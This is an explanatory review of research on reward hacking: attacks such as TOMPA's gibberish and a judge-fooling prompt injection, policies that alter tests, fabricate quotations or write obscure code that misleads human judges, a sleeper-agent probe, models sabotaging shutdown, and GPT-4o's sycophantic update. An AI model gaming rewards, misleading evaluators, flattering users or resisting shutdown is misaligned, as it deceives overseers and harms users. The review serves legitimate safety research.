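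Tamber and colleagues also trained 8-billion-parameter policies against the reward models that had received combined training. A language-model judge preferred these policies' answers to those of policies trained against an unprotected reward model, by 46% to 43% with a KL coefficient of 0.01 and by 46% to 40% with 0.02. The gains were modest but statistically significant, even though the reward models remained easy to fool by direct search.

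Retraining on disagreement might do little about the style biases that most reward models share. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three settings. One was code gaming, where a policy hardcodes the expected outputs or alters the tests instead of solving the problem. The figures below are for Llama-3.1-8B.

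| | Before RL | Ordinary PPO | Average of several reward models | Adv-RM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sycophancy rate | 34.1% | 67.6% | 49.8% | 47.6% |
| Response length, tokens | 142 | 341 | 219 | 198 |
| Code gaming rate | 3.8% | 56.9% | 40.6% | 36.4% |

Beigi and colleagues say disagreement is ineffective against such exploits because the reward models share the biases of their training data, but by their own figures Adv-RM prevented about 60% of the increase in sycophancy, 72% of the increase in length and 39% of the increase in code gaming. Reward models that share a bias can still disagree if they have it to different degrees. However, averaging several reward models prevented nearly as much without any attacking policy. Beigi and colleagues' own method, which uses a classifier on the reward model's activations to reduce the reward for suspicious responses, did better on all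 three measures, though a comparison run by a method's developers may favour that method.

### Would optimizing reward alone find the same errors?

Bukharin and colleagues rewarded their attacker for disagreement between reward models, which an ordinary policy is not rewarded for. Adv-RM's success rates may therefore be weak evidence of what harder optimization of the target's score would find.

Their ablations support this objection. When they weighted the two reward models equally, strict success fell from 92.91% to 16.41%. When they removed the threshold, it fell to zero, as the invented example suggests. Most of the attack's success thus came from the strong incentive to lower the comparison model's score.

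The target's scores support the same conclusion. In the data for the correlation test, the target scored the adversarial responses about as high as ordinary ones. This was a serious error, since the adversarial responses were bad, but a policy trained to raise its score from the target would gain little by switching to them. Excessive formatting may have raised scores more. Testing whether ordinary training would ever favour Adv-RM's exploits would require comparing their scores with those of the overoptimized policy's responses to the same prompts. If the exploits scored higher, the ordinary policy had failed to find them and might do so with longer training. If they scored lower, training would not favour them over the responses the policy already produced.

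The best evidence that ordinary policies do come near the errors Adv-RM found is that correcting those errors let ordinary training run two to three times longer. But every added pair has a typical answer as the preferred response and an unusual one as the rejected response, so the pairs may instead have taught the reward model to give unusual text lower scores in general. RRM, a simpler method that adds comparisons with responses to unrelated prompts, was also a strong baseline in these experiments, although its training was less stable than Adv-RM's. Some of the benefit may therefore come from showing the reward model more kinds of bad response, whether or not an attacker found them.

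The ordinary policy's low success rate also doesn't show that optimizing reward alone is harmless, because it comes from runs of 150 and 240 steps that started from a competent chat model. Zhang and colleagues did find extremely high-scoring gibberish when they rewarded an attacker only for the target reward model's score. But they remapped the attacker's tokens so that its ordinary sentences reached the reward model as nonsense, which gave their search a starting point that a normal policy doesn't have.

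Other methods replace the comparison model but still specify what counts as a bad response. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, trained a policy on reversed preferences, so that it tended to write responses people would reject. At each step, they took the policy's most likely tokens and chose among them by the target reward model's score plus a term for fluency. The search therefore favoured low-quality responses that the reward model scored highly. This method can find an error that every available reward model shares, provided the reversed policy writes that kind of response.

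For mathematics, correctness can serve as the signal. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) trained a generator to corrupt correct steps in solutions while a process reward model, which judges each step separately, learned to detect the errors. The generator earned 1 point for a wrong step that the reward model accepted and nothing for one that it caught, and lost a point if the step was still correct. A solver guided by the resulting reward model was on average 3.4 percentage points more accurate than one guided by the strongest competing process reward model. Unlike a missing full stop or a repeated prompt, a wrong step can look like ordinary mathematics. The generator learned from an automatic check that compared each step's wording, numbers and order of operations with those of a reference solution. Such a check can mistake an unusual correct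 step for a wrong one, and it requires a reference solution, which open-ended tasks don't have.

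## Gibberish that outscores good answers

Zhang and colleagues trained their attacker using only the target reward model's score, without Adv-RM's separate signal that a response was bad. Their method, the Token Mapping Perturbation Attack (TOMPA), scrambles the policy's text before it reaches the reward model, and the resulting gibberish received far higher scores than GPT-5's answers.

### A cipher between the policy and the reward model

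A language model chooses numbers that each stand for a token, and a program called a tokenizer turns them into text. TOMPA replaces each number with another according to a fixed rule Φ, and the reward model's tokenizer then decodes the result. This works like a substitution cipher. Suppose Φ always changes "the" to "Concat", "dog" to "jetzt" and "ran" to "LoginPage". When the policy writes "the dog ran", the reward model receives "Concat jetzt LoginPage".

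The training is otherwise ordinary GRPO. At each step, the policy writes eight responses of up to 2,048 tokens to each of 64 prompts. The reward model scores the scrambled version of each response alongside the unscrambled prompt. GRPO then raises the probability of the tokens the policy itself wrote in the higher-scoring responses. Zhang and colleagues applied no KL penalty. The attack doesn't need access to the reward model's weights or gradients.

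One of the two rules tested, random permutation, shuffles the vocabulary once, leaving only special control tokens in place. The other, identity token mapping, keeps each token's number but decodes it with the tokenizer of a different model family, so token 5,000 in Qwen's vocabulary becomes token 5,000 in Llama's.

### Scores and success rates

Zhang and colleagues mainly attacked Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which had ranked first on RewardBench 2, but also attacked a Qwen-based model from the same series. They trained on 10,000 real user prompts and tested on 100 prompts from a different source, with eight responses to each. An attack succeeded if the response scored above GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

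| | Llama reward model, mean score | Success | Qwen reward model, mean score | Success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 reference answers | +17.48 | | +8.12 | |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Identity token mapping | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| Random permutation | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

On the Qwen model, the permutation attack beat the reference at least once on 94 of the 100 prompts. The other six prompts therefore account for 48 of the attack's 57 failures.

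One test prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The permutation attack on the Llama model answered with strings such as "Enumeration", "Concat" and "BrowserAnimationModule", repeated among punctuation and fragments of several languages. This answer scored +43.75, while GPT-5's story scored +30.63. On average, the attack outscored GPT-5 by 26.3 points, which under the Bradley-Terry model means that a labeler would choose GPT-5's answer about once in 260 billion comparisons. This figure is implausible because the reward model is extrapolating far beyond the responses that labelers compared.

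The output of the identity attack on the Llama model is full of one reserved marker, a vocabulary entry that ordinary text never contains. Qwen's vocabulary is larger than Llama's, so Zhang and colleagues changed every token number beyond the end of Llama's list to the last valid one, which appears to be this marker. Removing reserved markers from responses might weaken this attack. But in the opposite direction, when Llama writes the response and Qwen's tokenizer decodes it, no number is out of range, and the attack still succeeded 97.9% of the time.

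Scrambling alone did not earn high scores from the reward model. Before training, the permuted responses scored −18.15 on average, well below random tokens, and only 1.1% outscored the reference. The scores may be this low because permuted prose keeps the repetition of real language, so the same few odd tokens recur where "the" and "of" had been. GRPO then raised the average by about 62 points.

### Only the full response scored high

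Zhang and colleagues also truncated the responses from the identity attack on the Llama model at every 256 tokens and scored each truncated version. The shortest versions had negative average scores. No version of up to 1,792 tokens reached the reference average of +17.48, and the average at 1,792 tokens was about +7. Adding the last 256 tokens raised the average above +30.

They conclude that the high score depends on length. Length isn't sufficient, because the random strings were also 2,048 tokens long and didn't score high. It may not be necessary either, since the last 256 tokens could contain a pattern that would raise a shorter text's score too. Scoring those tokens after a shorter beginning would test this. Training scored only complete responses, so the policy had no incentive to make the first 1,792 tokens score well on their own.

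### Why the starting point matters

A permutation is reversible, so the policy can still send the reward model practically any text it could have sent before. The permutation changes only how probable each text is at the start. If the chat model writes a text z with probability π₀(z), then a text y now reaches the reward model with probability

π₀(Φ⁻¹(y))

where Φ⁻¹ reverses the mapping. Scrambled English becomes as likely as English was, and a readable answer becomes as unlikely as the nonsense that the policy would have to write to produce it.

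GRPO compares responses sampled from the policy. These are readable in an ordinary run, but under the permutation they are all gibberish, so the updates can only favour some gibberish over other gibberish. A decent answer would have scored far above −18.15, but the policy had practically no chance of sampling one. The kind of exploit that RL finds therefore seems to depend on the responses the policy starts with, as well as on how strongly it is optimized.

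*RL's Razor* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. When the reward is either 0 or 1, many policies may earn the full reward. Under some regularity conditions, policy-gradient training converges to the one with the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy. Suppose a response earned 1 point for beating GPT-5's score and 0 otherwise. Excellent answers and TOMPA's gibberish would both earn the point, and the starting policy would determine which of them training produced. But Skywork's scores are not binary, and the gibberish scores higher than GPT-5's answers, so the theorem doesn't rule out that a long ordinary run would eventually switch from good answers to gibberish.

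The direct test would be to repeat the attack without the mapping. Zhang and colleagues report no such run, but other experiments come close.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used nearly the same recipe without a mapping. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the policy in the permutation attack on the Llama reward model, and ran GRPO with no KL penalty, eight responses per prompt and a limit of 2,048 tokens. For the reward, they fine-tuned Qwen3 models to grade responses from 0 to 9. Policies trained against judges that reason before grading learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that it supposedly violated, and add an assessment calling the refusal appropriate. These responses are useless to the user but readable. The grading scale may have influenced the result, because a maximum of 9 prevents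 gibberish from scoring far above a good answer.

Reward models from the Skywork family have no such maximum, and ordinary training against them has also produced readable text. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, ran GRPO against an earlier 8-billion-parameter Skywork model. In one comparison run, which started from a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average score on three chat benchmarks rose from 18.5 to 35.8, and accuracy on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU knowledge test, rose from 64.8% to 71.7%. A policy that had turned to gibberish would have failed the knowledge test. The smaller Llama policy that Lamparth and colleagues trained also kept its factual accuracy, and its reward model appears to be the same one that TOMPA attacked.

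These results suggest that the starting point matters, but each run also differs from TOMPA in the reward model, the size of the policy or the length of its responses. A further experiment could shuffle only 1% or 10% of the vocabulary to find out how far from ordinary language a policy has to start before training ends in gibberish.

### Would an ordinary policy gain by switching?

Readable text can score higher than GPT-5's average of +17.48. GPT-5 wrote its answers without optimizing for this reward model, and two of them still scored +28.75 and +30.63. A policy trained on the score in the ordinary way might do much better than GPT-5 while remaining readable. If it reached +45, training would give it no incentive to switch to gibberish that scores +44.

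If readable answers did stay near GPT-5's average, the outcome under a KL penalty would depend on how improbable the gibberish is under an unmapped chat model. Zhang and colleagues give no log-probabilities, so these figures are only illustrative. At 10 nats per token, about the rate for the string in the 2024 search, 2,048 tokens would total about 20,500 nats. The gibberish would then win only if β were below 26.3/20,500, or about 0.0013, a weaker penalty than developers commonly use. But repetitive text becomes easier to predict as the pattern continues. At an average of 1 nat per token, the threshold would be about 0.013, so a β of 0.01 would no longer rule out the gibberish.

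Even with no penalty, a policy that starts from ordinary answers needs a path to the gibberish. The length test suggests that this path might be hard to find, at least for that attack, because even most of the response earns little reward without its ending. TOMPA's policies found a path from scrambled text, but no one has shown one from readable answers.

### Comparison with the 2024 search

The high-scoring gibberish is surprising after the small gains of the token search by Kwa and colleagues.

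| | 2024 search | TOMPA, random permutation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model | Starling 7B-alpha | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B |
| Length of the string | 133 tokens | up to 2,048 tokens |
| Search method | gradient-guided edits to a string | RL on a policy, using only scores |
| Gain | 2.6 points above a chat model's average | 26.3 points above GPT-5's average |

The ratio between the gains means little because the baselines differ and the two reward models may use different scales. Still, if we read both gains as Bradley-Terry margins, 2.6 points corresponds to winning 93% of comparisons, while the larger gain corresponds to losing one in 260 billion.

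Any of the differences in the table could explain the gap. Starling may have smaller errors than Skywork's model. A string of 133 tokens may be too short, since the shortest pieces in TOMPA's length test had negative scores. The gradient search may also have stopped at a string that no small edit could improve, while RL sampled 512 whole responses per step and could change many tokens at once. But token edits sometimes work well. Tamber and colleagues' gradient-guided swaps raised rejected responses above preferred ones 95% of the time on another reward model, though this is easier than beating GPT-5.

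No experiment has separated these explanations. Running the gradient search on Skywork's model with strings of 133 and 2,048 tokens would test the effect of length, and running TOMPA on Starling would test the effect of the reward model. TOMPA shows that high-scoring errors exist but not how often the initial policy produces them, so it doesn't establish whether the errors have a heavy tail in Kwa and colleagues' sense.

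The starting point may matter less for a search that edits tokens directly. When Christian and colleagues asked for the best thing ever, their gradient search reached similar scores from a grammatical sentence about everyone having their own preferences (9.3) and from a row of x's (9.7). Both searches ended in broken but recognizable English. This is one comparison on one small model, but it suggests that strong dependence on the starting point may be specific to RL and other methods that learn from their own samples.

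### Constant answers written by hand

Before TOMPA, researchers had mostly designed non-linguistic exploits by hand. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) built "null models", which return the same text whatever the user asks. They submitted these models to AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 instructions on which GPT-4 compares each response with a reference answer. The target was therefore a language model that picks the better of two responses, not a reward model that returns a score.

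Simple appeals such as "Pick me!" won less than 1% of comparisons. The researchers then wrote a response that imitates the layout of the judge's own prompt. It appears to end the submitted answer, then adds an instruction to ignore what came before and a new instruction, "Output nothing", with two empty answers. The judge then seems to be comparing two identical blanks, and GPT-4 tends to pick whichever answer comes first, so it picks the null model. A variation in the layout makes the trick work when the order of the answers is reversed. This fixed text had a length-adjusted win rate of 76.8% on the benchmark, compared with 57.5% for the best verified real model.

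Zheng and colleagues raised the rate to 86.5% by adding a prefix of jumbled code and word fragments, which they found by random search. They tuned it on a public set of instructions, without using the benchmark's own, so it works on questions that were not used in the search. Zhang and colleagues class this work as manual, but the best result also needed an automated search.

Against GPT-4, an optimized string was ineffective without the hand-made text, so the search again needed a good starting point. On weaker judges, the search accounted for most of the success. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the judge, the hand-made response won 2.9% of the time, and adding the optimized prefix raised this to 95.4%. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the rate rose from 0.4% to 95.1%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the Llama judges are worse than GPT-4 at following instructions and so are less likely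 to follow the fake ones.

Filtering out improbable text did not reliably stop the cheating. Zheng and colleagues measured perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text poorly, in windows of 32 tokens. They set the limit at the highest value among GPT-4's answers so that the filter would not reject any of them. The hand-made response stayed under this limit, presumably because it consists mostly of ordinary English and formatting. TOMPA's strings look much stranger, but their repetition could also lower their perplexity. Zhang and colleagues leave defences to future work.

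## Does training on human feedback teach models to mislead? A disputed experiment

TOMPA's gibberish gets high scores from a reward model, but no reader would take it for an answer. Wrong answers that also convince people are harder to catch, because developers rely on human readers to notice when a reward model has gone wrong. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024, published at ICLR 2025), Wen, Zhong and colleagues reported that ordinary RLHF produces such answers. After training, their policies were hardly better at the tasks, but people accepted more of their wrong answers. Later in 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that faults in the training code may explain much of the result.

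Wen and colleagues call the effect unintended sophistry to distinguish it from experiments in which researchers deliberately make a model misleading by telling it to deceive, fine-tuning it on malicious behaviour or designing an exploitable reward. Wen and colleagues expected the effect because a policy that exploits the mistakes a reward model has learned from its raters may also exploit other people, whose verdicts it never sees during training.

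### The tasks, the rewards and the judges

The question-answering task used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues kept two of the four answers to each question, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The policy had to choose an answer and argue for it. The programming task used APPS, a set of algorithmic problems to solve in Python. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's unit tests, which check its output on particular inputs. Problems had 34 tests on average.

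The question-answering experiments used two reward models. The task-specific one was trained on about 8,500 human judgements of arguments about QuALITY passages. The general one was trained on about 38,700 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between two chatbots' answers.

The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they imitated how people check code. In a pilot study, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward was therefore 1 if a program passed the two easiest unit tests, those that most of the initial policy's programs passed, and 0 otherwise. This crude rule correlated with the judges' verdicts at 0.59, almost matching the correlation between judges (0.63). Actual correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49.

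Wen and colleagues started with Llama-2-7B for questions and DeepSeek-Coder-7B for programs. They fine-tuned each model on example solutions to get the initial policy, then trained it with PPO.

They hired 35 freelancers to judge the answers and 10 engineering and computer science students to judge the programs, after dropping candidates who were careless or agreed with every argument. The judges didn't know which policy had written a response, and they earned more for correct verdicts. The students had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. The freelancers could see the passage but had only three minutes per question. A passage of 5,000 tokens is roughly 3,700 words, which takes most adults about 15 minutes to read, so the freelancers had to skim or search.

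### More wrong answers accepted

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change in the judges' approval rate | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Judges' error rate | 42.9 → 58.5% | 40.8 → 48.2% | 31.3 → 45.7% |
| Wrong responses that judges accepted | 41.0 → 65.1% | 46.7 → 70.2% | 29.6 → 47.9% |

In the abstract of their ICLR version, Wen and colleagues report that accepted wrong responses rose by 24.1% for QuALITY and 18.3% for APPS. Both figures are percentage points (65.1 − 41.0 and 47.9 − 29.6), and the relative increases are 59% and 62%. The QuALITY figure comes from the task-specific reward model. With the general reward model, the rise was 23.5 points.

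The acceptance rates cover only questions that both the initial and the trained policy got wrong, so that judges faced equally wrong responses from each. Judges saw 250 questions per comparison, and given how Wen and colleagues sampled them, both policies probably got about 100 of these wrong. The difference between two acceptance rates then has a standard error of about seven points, so the rises are between 2.7 and 3.5 standard errors. This calculation treats every verdict as independent, although each judge gave many. A test comparing each judge's error rate on the two policies gave p-values of 0.003 for both question-answering settings and 0.049 for programming, which had only ten judges. The programming result is therefore the weakest statistically.

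After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, the judges did worse than chance at telling whether its answers were correct. They also seem to have rejected more correct answers than before. If about half the answers were wrong, the 24-point rise in the share of wrong answers accepted would by itself have raised overall approval by about 12 points, but approval rose by only 6.

The judges put at least as much effort into checking the trained policy's work. They used the full three minutes on either policy's answers to questions, and on programs they spent slightly longer with the trained policy's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. They were also more confident when they were wrong. On questions, more of their mistaken approvals came with 100% confidence, while on programs the increase was mainly at 75%, perhaps because the student judges knew how hard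 the problems were.

Wen and colleagues also trained policies with correctness as the reward and had judges assess responses to 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and the judges' acceptance of wrong responses rose much less than under the imperfect rewards. On the reading questions, the policy's arguments were generally unconvincing, and judges often chose "not sure". RL alone therefore doesn't make a policy persuasive, and the effect depends on what the reward measures.

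### Convincing quotes and unreadable code

The judges' written explanations of their verdicts helped Wen and colleagues see how the trained policies misled them. One question was what redirecting funds would do for open-access journals. Both policies chose the wrong answer, that publishers would end up with more money. The initial policy gave a loose argument about lower costs. The trained policy presented what looked like quotations from the passage, with named economists and figures such as $1.7 billion a year for the British economy. Wen and colleagues describe this evidence as fabricated, but the judge wrote that the statement and statistics showed the answer was right.

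The initial policy invented evidence too, but judges often found that evidence irrelevant or nonsensical. It also argued for one answer and then chose the other. The trained policy argued consistently for one answer and made subtler errors of cause and effect. When it quoted genuine text, it picked fragments that seemed to support the wrong answer.

The trained policy's wrong programs often passed all three to five tests that a judge wrote, whereas the initial policy's typically failed the first. The trained policy's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. In one example, the initial policy put its main logic in a short function called "check", where the judge could easily see the mistake. The trained policy used nested loops and no helper functions for the same problem. Its program passed every test the judge wrote but only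 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the initial policy's program.

Judges also looked for familiar errors, such as code that reads past the end of a list. In a problem about giving change at a cinema, the judge rejected the initial policy's program, which contained such an error. The trained policy's program had no obvious error of this kind, and the judge accepted it after it passed five tests.

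These tactics fit the programming reward closely. A program that passes the two easiest tests gets full reward even if it fails the other 32, and people also tend to write easy tests. Training could therefore have produced these tactics just by favouring programs that work on simple inputs, without teaching the policy anything about the judges.

Wen and colleagues then tried to detect the wrong responses from the policy's internal activations. They adapted a probe, a small classifier that reads those activations, from other researchers' work on a "sleeper agent", a model fine-tuned to write flawed code when a trigger appears in the prompt. The original probe had separated the sleeper agent's flawed programs from its sound ones almost perfectly, but even the best version did little better than chance on the policy trained with RLHF. One possible reason is that the sleeper agent had learned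 to write flawed code in response to a cue, which could leave a clear internal signal. A policy that doesn't internally represent that its answer is wrong might have no such signal.

### A reward model without the story

Chandna and colleagues had originally planned to build on this experiment. They reran the question-answering task with the general reward model and again saw the proxy reward rise during training while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained policies each favored one letter, either A or B, and chose it about 98% of the time. The initial policy that Wen and colleagues had released already answered B to 88.5% of questions.

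The training code cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Some cutting was unavoidable because Llama 2 can process only 4,096 tokens at once, but the limit was less than an eighth of that. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether each shortened story still contained enough information to answer the question. It classified 88.6% of the training stories and 86.4% of the validation stories as insufficient. GPT-4o could answer well over 90% of the questions from the full stories, so these classifications are probably a fair guide.

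A policy can't improve much under these conditions. If it answered every settled question correctly and guessed on the rest, its accuracy on the validation questions would be

13.6% + ½ × 86.4% = 56.8%

The initial policy was already right about 52% of the time. The real ceiling on accuracy may be somewhat higher, because GPT-4o judged whether the shortened story settled the answer unambiguously, and a story can make one answer more likely without settling it. Even so, the finding that RLHF barely improved accuracy is weak evidence about RLHF, because the policy had so little to learn from.

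The reward models had even less information. During PPO, both scored the question, the two possible answers and the policy's argument without access to any of the story. The task-specific model had also been trained on human judgements without the story in its input. A model like this can't distinguish a real quotation from an invented one, so it can only reward arguments that resemble the ones people liked. The fabricated evidence looks less surprising given that the policy had to support its answers from stories it had mostly not seen, and the reward model couldn't check that support.

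Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentions these limits. A table of training data in the paper's appendix does list the task-specific model's inputs without the story. But it also omits the story from the policy's inputs, although the policy received part of it, so a reader would probably have taken the omission for shorthand.

The run trained on correctness could not have exposed the fault either, because its reward compared the chosen letter with an answer key, which doesn't require the story. Wen and colleagues took the run's success as a sign that their RL code worked, and it does show that PPO could raise correctness.

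The programming code had a milder version of the problem. It cut prompts to 384 tokens, which removed part of the description from roughly a third of the problems, and it limited programs to the same length. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the output limit may have encouraged dense code, since a program that ran past it would be cut off and fail. The policy might also have written more complicated code to cover cases missing from its prompt. Either effect would make programs harder for judges to read, even if nothing in training rewarded misleading them. The researchers would still be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the programming result, and they did not retrain the programming policy.

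### The repaired run

For the question-answering task with the general reward model, Chandna and colleagues changed three things. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. They replaced Llama-2-7B with Llama-3.1-8B, which can read 128,000 tokens. They also rewrote the prompts, so that the policy reasoned before it answered and the reward model received instructions for judging evidence. In another run, they kept the new model and prompts but shortened the stories for the policy and again withheld them from the reward model.

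| | Stories cut or withheld | Full stories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2, original prompts | Accuracy falls slightly, from about 52% to 50% | Not possible with Llama 2's context limit |
| Llama 3.1, new prompts | Accuracy stays close to chance | Accuracy rises from 49% to 72% |

With the full stories, the proxy reward and accuracy rose together. The figures from the training curve are slightly different, rising from 36% to 70% with an early dip while the policy learned to finish its reasoning within the length limit. The policy also stopped favouring one letter. Even with the newer model, access to the story made about a twenty-point difference, so the original setup had removed most of the chance to earn reward by answering correctly.

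Chandna and colleagues attribute the exploitation seen in training entirely to the missing information, but their own runs show that it was not enough by itself to cause the fall in accuracy. When they cut and withheld the stories again with the newer model and prompts, accuracy did not fall. They did not find out whether the model or the prompts made the difference, because each run occupied eight Nvidia A100 processors for about three days. They argue that either explanation would show that the original result was fragile. If the newer model made the difference, the effect may not carry over to other models, and if the prompts did, it may disappear with small gains in realism.

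The rewritten prompts complicate this comparison. They describe a checker that marks each quotation as verified if it matches the story word for word and unverified otherwise, and they instruct the reward model not to trust unverified quotations. If the checker still ran when the stories were withheld, the reward model could have penalized invented quotations without access to the story. That would have blocked one of the main tactics in the original experiment, so the run would not have fully restored the original conditions.

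The two groups also use different tests for exploitation. Chandna and colleagues count it only when the proxy reward rises and accuracy falls, whereas Wen and colleagues look for approval that rises more than correctness. A run in which accuracy stays near chance is not exploitation by the first test, but it could be by the second if the policy's arguments had become more convincing. Only human judges could settle whether they had, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study.

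The same gap affects the successful run. Its policy answers 72% of questions correctly, but its remaining errors might be more persuasive than before. Chandna and colleagues reason that a policy must exploit its reward model before it can exploit people in the same way, so a policy that doesn't do the first is unlikely to do the second. That is plausible for the average response, but accuracy doesn't measure how people would judge the wrong ones.

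By a rough calculation, the repair could help even if the remaining wrong answers were just as convincing. With the original general reward, judges accepted a wrong answer on about 22% of all questions before training (48% wrong × 46.7% accepted) and 35% afterwards (50% × 70.2%). If they also accepted 70.2% of the repaired policy's wrong answers, they would accept a wrong answer on only about 20% of questions, because there would be fewer wrong answers. Each remaining error would still be harder to catch than before training.

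### The authors' reply

Chandna and colleagues published their re-examination as a forum post in December 2025 and included a reply from the original researchers, who defend the flawed rewards as part of the design. The original researchers call their experiment a model organism, meaning a model built to show a particular failure so that it can be studied. They wanted to find out what a policy learns from flawed supervision. They did not prompt or fine-tune it to deceive, and no reward function explicitly rewarded deception. Many ordinary rewards can be exploited, including models of human preference, and in their view using one doesn't make the resulting behaviour intentional. They also argue that the reward models' flaws differ enough from human weaknesses that the policy's success against human judges was a real and unintended result.

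They withheld the stories from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. Earlier research on supervising AI systems had also given judges less information than the models they judged. They say that truncation, which cut the stories short, is common in popular RL software and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts, even if the largest laboratories can. They accept that intention is a matter of degree and that people may draw the line in different places.

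The reply is strongest on intention, since nothing in the setup told the policy to deceive anyone and the judges were real people who had the passages in front of them. It is less convincing on realism. A hurried reader can look up a suspicious quotation, as the human judges could, but the reward model had no text to check. In the earlier study that provided the human judgements, judges without the full story had other help, such as a debate between two models and a tool that verified quotations. Limited human time might justify withholding the story from the reward model, but it doesn't explain why the policy, which was supposed to have read the story, saw only a tenth of it.

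The description of the experiment also changed, from a standard RLHF pipeline to a model organism. The paper had presented its practices as innocuous and contrasted itself with experiments that use rewards "designed to be hacked". A model organism supports a more limited claim, that a policy can learn to mislead people under a particular kind of bad supervision. It doesn't show how often ordinary training provides such supervision.

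In *Position*, a paper that Fluri co-supervised, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) propose that the evidence in studies of human-like misbehaviour should match the type of claim, so that a claim about causes needs more support than a claim about behaviour. They discuss experiments in which models sabotaged a mechanism for shutting them down, apparently to preserve themselves. A later investigation traced much of the behaviour to unclear instructions and an incentive to finish the task. By this standard, the claim that judges accepted more wrong responses from these particular policies is well supported, and the re-examination does not refute it. The claim that standard RLHF was the cause needed support from a run in which the policy and the reward model could read the story, and that run gave the opposite result in training.

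### When neither the policy nor its evaluator can check

Despite the dispute, the results from both groups fit a common explanation. A policy learns to persuade when neither it nor its evaluator can establish the truth. Suppose the reward for an answer is

v × (1 if the answer is correct, 0 if not) + the persuasiveness of the argument

where v is the extra credit that the reward model can give for being right. A reward model that can't tell right from wrong has v = 0. A policy that can't tell is right half the time on a two-way question, whatever it does. In the original question-answering runs, both were nearly blind, so training could raise the reward almost only through the argument. With the full stories, v was positive and the policy could act on it, and accuracy rose.

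The formula suggests that training might teach the policy to mislead even if either the policy or the reward model has read the story. If only the policy has read it, the reward model gives no direct credit for a correct answer, but a correct answer may still be easier to defend with genuine evidence. Persuasion and accuracy would then improve together, unless the wrong answer is as easy to defend. If only the reward model has read it, the policy can't find the right answer, but invented quotations no longer earn reward, so the policy might learn to admit that it doesn't know if the reward allows that.

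The run with correctness as the reward comes close to this second case. Its reward came from an answer key that included every correct answer, but if the run used the same cut stories, the policy could seldom work out which answer was correct. Judges accepted far fewer wrong answers in this run than in the runs with reward models. However, the reward did not depend on the argument, so this run removed the reward for persuasion as well as adding one for accuracy.

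The programming task resembles the case in which the policy has more information than its evaluator. About two thirds of the problem descriptions fitted within the length limit, and the initial policy solved roughly 35% of the problems, but the reward checked only two easy tests. The policy became more misleading even though it could usually see the full problem, which suggests that a weak evaluator may be enough to teach a policy to mislead. The length limits leave some doubt, which could be removed by retraining the policy with longer limits and the same two-test reward, then showing its programs to new judges.

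The question-answering task would allow a cleaner test. Researchers could give the full story to both the policy and the reward model, to only one of them, or to neither, while keeping the language model and prompts the same. Judges would assess wrong answers from all four policies. Varying the judges' time limit would show how far they can make up for a weak reward model, something the original study did not test. If fifteen minutes with the passage brought acceptance of wrong answers back to its initial level, developers could detect most of the damage by carefully checking a small sample of responses.

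Chandna and colleagues agree that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they say this has already happened in deployed systems trained on user feedback. But they doubt that this experiment measures how strong the incentive is when paid annotators provide the feedback. Their runs give good reason to distrust the reported size of the effect for question answering, but they retested only one of the three settings.

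## User approval as the reward: the GPT-4o update and simulated users

Researchers had hired the raters in the dispute over misleading answers. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT trained partly on approval from its own users, then withdrew it within days because it was too agreeable. This is a well-documented case of a natural-looking exploit reaching a deployed product. Five months earlier, a research group had produced a more extreme exploit of this kind with simulated users.

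### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI began rolling out the update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. That night it edited the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, published on 29 April.

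The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May. Besides flattering users, the updated model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts an exchange, reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger. ChatGPT supplied them, including "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew".

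OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

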